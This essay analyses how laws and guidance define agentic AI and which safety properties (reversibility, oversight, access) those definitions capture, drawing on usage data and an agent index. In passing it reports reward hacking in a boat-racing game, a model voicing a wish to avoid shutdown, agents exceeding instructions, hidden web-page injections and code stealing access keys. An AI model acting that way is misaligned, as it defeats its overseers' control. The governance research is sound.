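1. Describing software as a mind. Guidance from New South Wales, for example, says that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". Osmond and Jego object that a language model predicts text, and they worry that regulators will try to govern its supposed judgment instead of the permissions that developers give it.
2. Defining agentic AI by the number of agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term for several coordinated agents. Osmond and Jego think that one agent is enough.
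3. Treating autonomy as a level. In their view, a model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with tools, which is a change of structure and not of degree.
4. Mistaking stored text for learning. An agent's model usually stays fixed after release. What looks like memory is software that saves notes and adds them to the model's later inputs.

Their practical aim is sensible. They want regulators to examine the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tool permissions, the system's isolation and the code that runs the loop, all of which an auditor can check.

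The paper's survey was partly out of date when it appeared on 31 March 2026. For NIST, the paper relies on the 2023 risk framework, although NIST's January 2026 notice describes agents in terms of scaffolding and tools, much as the paper recommends. For Singapore, it uses a 2020 framework, although the country had launched one specifically for agents in January 2026.

The first objection also overstates how much describing agents in mental terms misleads regulators. Osmond and Jego criticise the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, for saying that agents plan and reason, and for worrying that an agent's purposes might be too broad. But the ICO also warns about a system "being given access to personal data beyond what is necessary". That warning is about what people allow an agent to access, which is what Osmond and Jego want regulators to focus on.

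The fourth objection is correct about models but not about systems. Suppose the purchasing agent saves a note that an almond blend is an acceptable substitute for oat milk. Its model is unchanged, but next month the agent buys the blend when it would previously have asked the manager. Osmond and Jego write that in such cases "the system has not changed at all". But the Act distinguishes models from systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes its statement that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". If the saved notes are part of the system, then the system has changed, and a regulator has good reason to care. Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory as a form of adaptiveness under Article 3(1).

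Osmond and Jego also argue that the Act's division of responsibility between providers and deployers can't accommodate a company that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a customer database. Nannini and colleagues argue more convincingly that the Act regulates both the general-purpose model and the AI system built with it, and that each can have a different provider. The company that built the agent would be the provider of the system, and also its deployer if it uses the agent itself.

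The definition that Osmond and Jego propose has several of the faults they criticise. It uses mental vocabulary ("perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions"), requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, and never mentions a loop. The most serious problem is its last condition, that the system be "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this condition means that a system that got round its guardrails would no longer be an agent, so a law that used this wording might stop applying when people most needed it.

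### Whether autonomy is a difference in kind

If the third objection is right, the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the EU AI Act is a mistake.

Part of this argument is clearly right, because a scale that records only how closely a person supervises a system would miss whether the system has tools. A chatbot without tools cannot buy anything, even if nobody supervises it. Somebody must first add a scaffold and tools to make it a purchasing agent. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, likewise defines agents as models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

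But a loop can run with very different amounts of supervision. Suppose a coding agent runs 200 commands to fix a bug. Its owner could require approval for all 200, for the 20 that change files, or for none. Most people would say the agent becomes more autonomous as fewer commands need approval, even though the loop stays the same.

Osmond and Jego's own wording allows for degrees of autonomy. They identify autonomy with the loop in one place, but elsewhere they call it the absence of "a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the action. An agent whose owner approves every command is autonomous by the first account but not by the second. The second account allows for degrees because a developer can require confirmation for some tools and not for others.

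They also write that developers do not create an agent by reducing human presence, but sometimes developers do. A programmer might ask a chatbot for a command, paste it into a computer, and paste the result back into the chat. This is already a loop, with a person carrying the messages. If the programmer then installs a scaffold that does the copying, the chatbot becomes a coding agent, and the change in structure is also the reduction in human involvement.

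A law could deal with both by checking first whether a model's output can trigger actions, and then how many of those actions a person approves. Donnat, an independent researcher, also rejects a single scale of autonomy, but she proposes replacing it with eight separate dimensions instead of a yes-or-no test. Eight dimensions better reflect how agents differ in practice, but would be cumbersome as a legal threshold.

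### Prompts and permissions as limits

Osmond and Jego also claim that an agent's purpose can't become too broad on its own, because the agent is "strictly bound by the system prompt and the specific API tools" available to it. (An API lets one program use another.) If this were true, a regulator could learn everything an agent might do by reading its prompt and its list of tools.

The claim is weakest for the system prompt, because a prompt is text that the model receives along with its other input, and a model can fail to follow it. Osmond and Jego make this point themselves when they object to the proposal for AI that obeys treaties, saying that asking a model to check its own tool calls "is not a structural constraint". A prompt that tells a booking agent never to spend more than $900 also relies on the model to comply.

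Permissions are much stronger. If the bank refuses any charge above $900, nothing the model outputs can make a larger one go through. Nannini and colleagues similarly want companies to limit an agent's access with controls outside the generative model. But permissions restrict an agent only as tightly as they are written, and permission to run code restricts it very little.

Osmond and Jego allow for such cases by adding that an agent can exceed its intended scope if the developer failed to set up adequate access controls. This exception makes the claim impossible to disprove, because any breach would show that the controls had been inadequate. The claim is then a reasonable rule about who should take responsibility, but it does not help a company predict what its agent will do. The company needs to know that before it can decide which controls are adequate.

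### One agent or several

Public bodies disagree about whether "agentic AI" requires more than one agent. The EDPS and the OECD use the term for several coordinated agents. The European Commission's help page says only that people sometimes use the term this way, but a 2025 Commission report, which Osmond and Jego quote, defines agentic AI as "a multi-agent system". Darous quotes the Spanish data protection authority, which refers to "one or more agents", and the ICO, which counts a language model combined with other tools as agentic AI. CIANum, a French advisory body on AI, uses the same definition for agents and agentic AI.

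Inria (2026), France's national research institute for computing, reports that all the definitions it considers include collaboration between several agents. Darous also finds general agreement on this, although the Spanish and British wording he quotes doesn't require such collaboration.

Osmond and Jego are right that the number of agents is a poor measure of what a system can do. A single agent that can edit a live customer database could do far more damage than ten models that only send each other messages. The number also depends partly on programming style. A developer can give one model three sets of instructions and call the result three agents, or combine the instructions and call the result one agent.

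They warn that defining agentic AI as requiring several agents creates a "safe harbour" for single agents. That would be a serious flaw in a binding rule, but the definitions they criticise for this come from non-binding guidance and reports. Under EU law, a single purchasing agent is an AI system whether or not anyone calls it agentic.

The OECD's distinction does have a use, because groups of agents can cause problems that no single agent causes alone. Suppose a chain gives each of its six cafés a purchasing agent with a spending limit of $2,000. All six see that the shared warehouse is short of oat milk, and each orders 40 cases for $1,440. Every order is within its limit and looks normal to the wholesaler. Together the agents have bought 240 cases for $8,640, but the chain needed only 40.

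Gardhouse and Oueslati's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* identifies a gap in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact, but it gives no guidance on how to reduce them or on whether model providers are responsible for doing so. A rule about interactions would be more useful than a special name for a group of interacting agents. It could also cover agents that belong to different companies, which might not count as agentic AI in the OECD's sense because nobody coordinates them.

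### Six systems under five definitions

The next table applies five definitions to the following products:

- A spam filter, trained on labelled emails, moves suspicious messages to a junk folder.
- A chatbot has no tools and answers its user's questions.
- A document-search assistant lets its model decide which company files to search and when to search again, but can only read them.
- An email workflow passes each customer's message to a model, which sorts it and drafts a reply. A program then sends the reply without anyone reading it.
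- A coding agent edits and runs code, and its owner approves every command.
- A group of purchasing agents divides up a chain's orders and places them with nobody watching.

The classifications involve some judgment, especially where the wording leaves room for argument.

| System | AI system, EU Article 3(1) | AI agent, OECD | AI agent, NIST's January 2026 description | Anthropic's workflow or agent | "Electronic agent" in US contract law |
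|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Arguable | No, because it has no generative model | Neither | Arguable |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | Probably not | No | Neither | Only if a business uses it to deal with customers |
| Document-search assistant | Yes | Arguable, because it only reads | Yes, but probably outside NIST's request | Agent | Probably not |
| Email workflow | Yes | Arguable | Probably not | Workflow | Yes |
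| Coding agent with approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent | No, if a person approves everything |
| Group of purchasing agents | Yes, as one system or several | Yes, and also agentic AI | Yes | Agents | Yes |

All six products are AI systems under Article 3(1). Nannini and colleagues would expect this, because the Act distinguishes between AI systems in its rules on use rather than in its definition.

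A spam filter could arguably count as an agent under the OECD's description. It perceives messages, acts on a mailbox, pursues a goal and copes with new inputs, and the words "using tools as needed" make tools optional. Calling it an agent seems odd, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

Requiring a person's approval changes the result only in the last column, "electronic agent". The coding agent counts as an agent for the OECD, NIST and Anthropic even when its owner approves every command, but it is then not an electronic agent, which must act at least partly without a person's review. Anthropic would not call the email workflow an agent, because a programmer fixed its steps, but it is an electronic agent and could commit its owner to thousands of refunds before anyone reviewed them.

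These results make sense given what each definition is for, but a legislator couldn't simply borrow one of the definitions. Anthropic's distinction would leave out the email workflow, and the contract-law definition would leave out the coding agent, although people might reasonably want rules for both.

### What a separate category would gain

A separate legal definition would mainly let lawmakers attach duties to agents that the high-risk list omits. For instance, a law could require every agent that spends money to keep a record of its actions or to have a working off-switch. Those duties would cover the Brussels purchasing agent because it can spend the chain's money, even though restocking cafés isn't a high-risk use.

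A shared category might also help with testing. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy and consistency, are poorly suited to agents. In an experiment they describe, Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version with better models and oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Testing at Anthropic's offices would therefore have poorly predicted how the agent performed for a customer.

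Gardhouse and colleagues conclude from such cases that the Act relies on fragile assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. They want policymakers to change their approach, but most of their criticism concerns monitoring, enforcement and the sharing of responsibility. Adding a definition of "agent" to Article 3 would not require anyone to monitor the vending machine after its sale.

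### How firms could avoid a separate category

If the law attached extra duties to agents, companies would have a reason to sell products that fall just outside the definition. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes agents both technically, as general-purpose models with scaffolding, and operationally, by their autonomy and ability to interact with the world. A legislator could base a definition on either description, but companies could easily get around either one.

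| Legal test | How a firm could avoid it | What the product could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the next step | Write 50 fixed sequences and have the model pick one | Make payments without approval |
| Several agents work together | Combine them into one | The same work with the same permissions |
| The system contains a generative model | Use a model trained only to output orders | Place orders unsupervised |
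| Nobody approves each action | Add a button that users press without reading | Nearly everything it did before |
| The system changes external state | Have the agent write a payment file that an ordinary script sends at midnight | Move the money |

Some changes of this kind do not harm the public. A purchasing product limited to 50 fixed sequences can do less than one that chooses its own steps, and its owner can inspect all 50. A law that pushed companies towards that design might be working well. The payment file, however, adds a piece of software and leaves the customer's money just as exposed. A court could treat the agent and the script as one system, but only if someone first noticed the connection.

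Drafters could avoid much of this by attaching duties to actions, much as the US weapons directive attaches them to selecting and engaging targets. A rule on AI systems that can trigger payments without a person's approval would cover the purchasing agents, a workflow that issues refunds and the agent that writes a payment file, and nobody would have to decide which of them is an agent. Nannini and colleagues similarly advise providers that want to comply with existing law to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than with a classification of its design.

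This makes the case for new duties stronger than the case for a new definition. A definition would still be necessary for any duty that makes sense only for systems that take many steps, such as a requirement to test how often a small early mistake ruins a long task, which would be pointless for a spam filter. That definition could be narrow, and a company that escaped it would avoid one test but still have to follow the rules on payments.

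## Which senses of agency and which safety properties the definitions record

A rule on AI systems that can trigger payments without approval depends on what a system can change and whether anybody checks first, but other facts also affect how dangerous an agent is. Three research papers, two from 2023 and one from 2025, describe what makes a system agentic and what harm can follow. This section derives a list of properties from their reasoning and compares the official definitions against it.

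### Three accounts of what makes a system agentic

The two papers from 2023 are older than most of the agents now on sale, but later work still borrows from them. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They named four characteristics that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

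- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal although nobody has specified how.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if its purpose were to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions far ahead.

They illustrate this with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and takes notes. With a more agentic system, the user supplies only the topic and no longer decides which papers are relevant.

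Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and they distinguish agency from ordinary bugs. In one of their examples, a program trained to score highly in a boat-racing game left the course and earned a high score by going round in circles, without finishing the race. The program had successfully pursued the wrong objective, which its developers had chosen.

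Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy. They call many factory robots autonomous because the robots work for long periods without an operator, but not agents, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, proposed the term "agenticness" the same year. It means how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide it into four components:

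- Goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
- Environmental complexity: how many fields, parties and tools are involved, and over how long a period.
- Adaptability: how well the system copes with circumstances nobody expected.
- Independent execution: how reliably it succeeds with little human help.

In one hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented this. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let an unreliable agent buy anything, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent.

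The mistake was expensive because the agent could pay and the ticket was non-refundable, but none of the four components covers either fact. Shavit and colleagues address both in their recommendations, for example by suggesting that users approve large, irreversible transactions.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and derives four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It grades each dimension from 0 to 5, adapting the autonomy grades from SAE's levels of driving automation. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to generating new goals without limit, and generality ranges from having no ability to being able to perform every human cognitive task.

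Efficacy is the most useful addition. It measures how much an agent can change and how much its surroundings matter to people. A financial adviser that only recommends trades has far less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, even if both contain the same model. The score comes from this grid:

| What the agent can change | Simulated environment | Mediated by people | Physical environment |
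|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearly everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used the four dimensions to profile real systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which can operate a computer, both score 3 for autonomy. Claude also scores 3 for efficacy, but AlphaGo scores 1 because it can affect only the game.

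However, an agent that wires money abroad fits neither the grid's "mediated" category, in which a person carries out the effect, nor its "physical" category, in which the agent handles tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance and suggest that later versions could account for speed, scale and reversibility.

### Eight properties that change the risk

The papers' lists overlap, and some of their best points about harm concern matters outside the lists. Taken together, they support eight safety-relevant properties. The agent that books a flight to Lisbon shows how each one works:

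1. Effect on external state. If the agent only recommends a flight, the traveller may notice that the date is wrong. If it buys the ticket, the mistake costs money at once.
2. Breadth of access. An agent that can reach only one airline's booking page can make only a few kinds of mistake. If it can also use the traveller's email and bank account, one error or one hijacking can do damage in all three.
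3. Effective oversight. A person can catch a bad purchase only with enough time and information to understand it. Shavit and colleagues point out that people who have to approve many decisions must approve each one quickly.
4. Length and complexity of the goal. Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Complex goals are also harder to check, because a result can be wrong in ways that nobody thought to test.
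5. Vagueness of instructions. "Book the 6 p.m. flight on Friday" leaves little room for a wrong turn. "Sort out my trip" leaves a lot, and the agent may fill the gaps in ways the traveller would have refused.
6. Harmful capability. An agent that can find security holes in an airline's website could do far more damage than one that can only fill in forms, whether it acts by mistake or on a criminal's orders.
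7. Tendency to exceed instructions. When the traveller's card is declined, one agent stops and another looks for a different card. They may be equally capable, but harm is likelier with the second.
8. Reversibility. A refundable ticket turns a mistake into an inconvenience. A non-refundable one makes the same mistake permanent.

The 2023 papers' definitions of agency leave out harmful capability and the tendency to exceed instructions. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from how well a system performs, but they also want developers to test whether an agent could help with cyberattacks or propaganda. Chan and colleagues treat unwanted goals as a possible result of agency. They cite an experiment in which more training of a certain kind made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid being shut off. They caution that expressing a goal is different from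 pursuing it.

The properties also interact, so adding up eight scores would be misleading. Broad access matters much less if every action is easy to undo, and a tendency to exceed instructions does little harm in a sealed test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless developers wholly contain the system's effects, robustly align its capabilities and significantly limit them.

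The list describes one system at a time, so it leaves out harms that come from scale. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each of the algorithm's recommendations could look harmless on its own.

### What the official wording covers

The next table applies the list to twelve definitions and tests from earlier sections. A definition "names" a property if the property is part of the test or the text lists it. It "implies" a property if the wording touches on it without requiring anyone to assess it. Properties that appear in neither column are missing from the definition. The table covers only the wording of each definition or test, not other provisions of the same law.

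| Definition or test | Main sense of agency | Names | Implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | Perceiving and acting | None | Effect on external state, oversight |
| OECD, "AI agent" | Pursuing a goal | None | Effect on external state, breadth of access, oversight |
| ISO/IEC 22989, "autonomy" | Setting one's own goals | Oversight | Tendency to exceed instructions |
| SAE driving levels | Operating unsupervised | Oversight | Breadth of access |
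| US weapons directive | Operating unsupervised | Effect on external state, oversight | Harmful capability, reversibility |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Operating unsupervised | Oversight | Effect on external state |
| Anthropic, "agent" | Pursuing a goal | Vagueness of instructions | Length and complexity of the goal |
| NIST, January 2026 request | Pursuing a goal | Effect on external state | Breadth of access, oversight, length and complexity of the goal, vagueness of instructions |
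| EU Code of Practice, sources of risk | Operating unsupervised | Breadth of access, oversight, length and complexity of the goal, harmful capability, tendency to exceed instructions | Effect on external state |
| California, "catastrophic risk" | Operating unsupervised | Oversight, harmful capability, tendency to exceed instructions | Effect on external state, reversibility |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, "control incident" | Acting for someone else | Tendency to exceed instructions | Oversight |
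| US contract law, "electronic agent" | Acting for someone else | Oversight | Effect on external state |

Some entries are debatable. Anthropic's distinction, for instance, is about who chooses the steps. Leaving the steps open is only one kind of vagueness, since an agent that books travel could choose all of its own steps towards a very precise goal.

Every row except Anthropic's includes oversight, as expected given that most people use "autonomous" to mean "unsupervised". But nearly all the definitions record only whether a person has a role, not how well the person performs it, with the exception of California's, which uses the phrase "meaningful human oversight".

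None of the definitions mentions reversibility. Only rules about weapons and mass casualties imply it, because the harm they cover is permanent. This is a serious omission for ordinary office software, where the same deletion may be trivial in one database and disastrous in another.

The rules for frontier models include harmful capability and the tendency to exceed instructions, while definitions of agents mostly leave both out. This is probably because each group of documents records what its main readers can find out. Developers can test a model more thoroughly than their customers can, but usually only the customers know what it is connected to, so a complete picture requires both the rules and the definitions.

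Researchers focus more on goals than lawmakers do. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists goal complexity and coordination between agents among the attributes of agentic AI. In the table, only the EU Code includes anything similar to goal complexity, as it counts long-term planning as a source of risk. Lawmakers may have good reason to focus less on goals, because a court can establish whether an agent paid an invoice much more easily than it can establish how complex the agent's goal was.

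Most of the definitions treat agency as operating unsupervised or pursuing a goal. Only ISO/IEC bases its test on whether a system sets its own goals. The definitions mention acting on someone else's behalf mainly where money or permission is in dispute.

That sense of agency is easy to overlook among the others. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) reports that an advocacy group distinguishes "agenticity" from "agentiality". Agenticity, a word the group borrowed from OpenAI, is the ability to pursue complex goals with little supervision. Agentiality is the degree to which a system has real authority to represent its user. A shop's sales assistant could need high agenticity to plan a month-long campaign to sell a customer a more expensive sofa, but it would have no agentiality for that customer because it works for the shop. The eight properties would reveal almost nothing about whose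 interests it serves.

Osmond and Jego argue that existing rules cover AI that poses no special risk as an agent but miss the engineering decisions that do create risk. The table supports this criticism of the EU's definition of an AI system, which names none of the eight properties, but not of the EU's rules as a whole, since the Code of Practice names tool access and oversight.

They also object to the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, aiming its principles at the most advanced AI models. They argue that an advanced model used only to write text has no agency, while a smaller, older one with permission to edit a database has a lot. This is a good reason to examine permissions, but not to ignore capability. If both models had permission to edit the same database, the more advanced one could probably find more ways to misuse it.

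### An unattended fare tracker and a supervised payment assistant

A fare tracker runs for a month with nobody watching. Its language model picks which public fare pages to read next, and the tracker can write prices only in its own file. A payment assistant at a travel company uses the same model and can pay hotels from the company's account, but an accountant must approve every payment.

The OECD's scale of "action autonomy" gives the tracker a high grade, because no person consents to anything it does. The payment assistant gets a low grade. These grades correctly reflect whether a person consents, but they would be a very poor guide to which product a company should worry about.

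Suppose the payment assistant proposes 200 payments a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the accountant catches 95% of the errors. Then two proposals a day are wrong, and one bad payment gets through about every ten days. If the accountant is tired and catches only half the errors, one gets through every day. The tracker's usual mistake is a wrong price in a file.

NIST's January request distinguishes the two better because it covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which the payment assistant can do and the tracker apparently can't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would also give the tracker an efficacy of 0, because it only observes.

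Even Chan and colleagues' "directness of impact" works poorly here. It measures whether a system's actions affect the world without a person in between, so the payment assistant gets a low rating because of the accountant's approval. A system scores high only if it can change things and nobody checks its actions. The list of eight separates what a system can change from whether anybody checks, because a check can fail while the system still has access to the bank account.

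A careful accountant could still make the payment assistant's expected losses quite small, so the company would probably be foolish to remove the approval step. Approval makes harm less likely, but it doesn't reduce the size of a harmful payment that the accountant misses.

### Two agents at the same level

Suppose that two companies each tell an agent to remove duplicates from a list of 50,000 customers. Both agents use the same model and work at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Both companies have classed deleting a duplicate as routine, so neither agent asks before deleting one.

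The agents differ only in their permissions. The first can move records to a bin that keeps them for 30 days. The second can delete records permanently, and its company has no backup. Each agent wrongly removes one record in a thousand, so each removes the records of 50 real customers. An employee at the first company restores the records after the complaints start, but the second company permanently loses those customers' order histories.

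Nearly every definition in the table treats these two agents alike. Both are AI systems under EU law, neither is autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense, and both are agents by Anthropic's test. NIST's test distinguished the fare tracker from the payment assistant, but it can't distinguish these two, because both change a customer list outside the agent. The Code of Practice lists access to tools as a source of risk, but a provider who knew only that each agent had a "customer database" tool would not know about the bin.

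Shavit and colleagues offer a better way to tell them apart. They recommend that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval in advance. By that principle, the first company can reasonably let its agent work alone and read the log the next day. The second should require approval for permanent deletions or set up a bin from which deleted items can be restored.

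The bin is part of the database, so someone could inspect the agent's model, scaffold and list of tools without finding out that it exists. This may be why definitions of AI systems leave out reversibility, which often depends on the other software involved, a bank's refund policy or whether someone made a recent backup. These conditions are hard to write into a definition of an agent, which is another reason to attach rules to actions such as permanent deletion.

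### Whether other provisions fill the gaps

The EU AI Act's broad definition in Article 3(1) omits properties such as reversibility. Its defenders can respond, as they do to criticism of its low autonomy threshold, that these properties belong in the rules on intended purpose, risk categories and oversight rather than in the definition.

The defence is strongest on intended use, which can reveal dangers that the eight properties miss. For example, the Act's high-risk list includes tools that rank job applicants, even though such a tool may have access only to their CVs. A law based only on agentic properties might not cover it, although an unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job.

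But an agent's intended purpose reveals less about the steps it will take to achieve that purpose. Anyone who gives an agent permission to delete customer records can foresee that it may delete the wrong one, even though a developer may be unable to predict that it will delete a particular record at 3 a.m. Osmond and Jego therefore overstate their case when they argue that developers cannot foresee an agent's steps because it generates new, unprogrammed ones towards its objective. The Act's concept of intended purpose gives no reason to record the agent's permission to delete.

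Risk categories have a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues objected in 2023 that the draft Act's tiers depended on how and where people used a system, so they did not cover the development of agentic systems that might be dangerous in many fields. The final Act partly addresses this with its rules for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice under those rules names more of the eight properties than any other text in the table. Neither company cleaning its customer list is likely to benefit directly, because those duties fall on the model's provider.

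Kasirzadeh and Gabriel support regulation in proportion to risk and see value in separate rules for fields such as driving and education. But they point out that the same model can have very different profiles as developers add tools or memory, or as it gains many users. A risk category assigned at sale may therefore be out of date after the first software update.

The Act's duty to design for human oversight could fill the gap on the quality of supervision, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and neither the payment assistant nor the two database agents appear to be high-risk. Other laws fill part of the gap. For example, EU data protection law requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss, so the company without a backup may already be breaking it. No comparable law would apply if the lost records were recipes, which aren't personal data.

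Testing is another way to look for the missing properties, and NIST's risk framework relies on it heavily. Osmond and Jego say that conventional testing can't reliably validate an agent, because it compares a fixed output with a known answer. Shavit and colleagues agree that testing agents is hard, but they suggest two methods. A company can test each subtask separately, starting with risky actions such as payments, and then run the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Neither method guarantees that rare errors will appear, so they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions.

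The defence fails when someone uses the definition without the rest of the law. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that "agentic AI" covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows, and that government buyers could get capabilities and risks they did not expect. A procurement officer who copies a definition of "AI agent" into a contract gets its scope but none of the duties that lawmakers attached to it elsewhere. The officer would do better to ask the supplier what the product can change, which accounts it can use, how many approvals a person must give per hour, and which actions are irreversible.

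Chan and colleagues went further and suggested a threshold of agency above which regulators could keep systems out of fields such as health care, finance and energy. Setting one would require combining several characteristics into a single level, which can easily mislead, as the payment assistant shows. A health regulator could instead set separate limits. It might allow an agent to read appointment records all night without supervision, but require a doctor's approval before it changes a prescription and forbid it to erase a patient's history.

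## Whether less human involvement means more risk

Most definitions of autonomy are based on how little a person is involved in a system's work, and many readers take a high level of autonomy as a warning. Mitchell and colleagues argued, mostly on conceptual grounds, that risk rises with autonomy. Researchers can now check part of that argument against records of agents in use, surveys of products and experiments on approval.

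### Anthropic's records of its own products

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own software on Claude. The other comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees these customers' tool calls only one at a time.

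The developer was measuring its own products, and it has a commercial interest in people trusting agents to work alone. It used Claude to classify the tool calls, and its researchers could not check the results against the underlying records because of privacy rules.

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn, from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand ran longer than a threshold that rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same unsupervised job sooner.

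Users also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Claude scored the customers' tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Risk ranged from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy ranged from low, where the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, to high, where it was operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

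| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

These averages show that an agent with little autonomy can do risky work and that a very independent one can do harmless work. But they compare different jobs, so they don't show how removing supervision would change the risk of any one job. People may watch agents that handle medical records more closely because mistakes there are serious, and the same agents might be far more dangerous if nobody watched them.

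The scores also have limitations. A risk score of 2.2 seems low for trading cryptocurrency, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the key thefts were security tests. The autonomy score also measures something different from the approval figures, because an agent following precise orders could score low even if it worked all night while its owner slept.

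Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That share is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. It also counts every call equally, so 200 file edits by a coding agent count 200 times as much as one disastrous email.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. However, the true figure could be higher if people reviewed work where Anthropic couldn't see it. Involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

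### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers many companies but relies on public documents instead of usage records. Staufer and colleagues asked AI research tools for candidates, found 95, and narrowed them to 30. Besides passing the tests of agency, a product had to attract enough public interest or come from a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be publicly available and usable without engineering skills.

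The researchers recorded 45 fields of information for each product in the index, including its level on Feng and colleagues' operator-to-observer scale. They tried some of the interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved, so a product's level reflects what it allows according to its documents, which may differ from how people use it. Claude Code spans levels 1 to 4, depending on its settings.

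| Type of product | Usual level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools (12) | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents (5) | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow platforms (13) | 1 to 2 while a customer designs the agent, often 3 to 5 once it runs | 66% |

Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty. For 25 of the 30 products, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had safety documents specific to the agent rather than its model.

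Buyers therefore learn least about the kinds of product that can run with the least supervision. This is partly because the large AI developers publish the most, and several of them sell chat assistants. An empty field doesn't prove a product is unsafe, because the company may test it privately. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

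The index contains a hint that less supervised products have more problems. Two of the five browser agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, compared with six of the other 25 products. But five products are too few to support a conclusion, and browser agents read web pages written by strangers, which exposes them to hidden instructions however closely anyone supervises them.

### Scoring autonomy from an agent's code

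Public documents can be vague, so Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, proposed reading an agent's code instead. Their method doesn't require anyone to run the agent, which makes it cheap and avoids harm during the test. A reviewer rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. The first two concern the agent's impact and the other three concern oversight:

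- Actions: the agent can only converse, can use preset tools, or can run any code.
- Environment: it has restricted access, runs in a container that protects the host computer, or can reach both the computer and the internet.
- Orchestration: the sequence of steps is fixed, flexible but limited in length, or unlimited.
- Human in the loop: the agent always consults a person, consults one only about when to stop, or never does.
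- Observability: users get explanations or a dashboard, there are only logs, or there are no logs.

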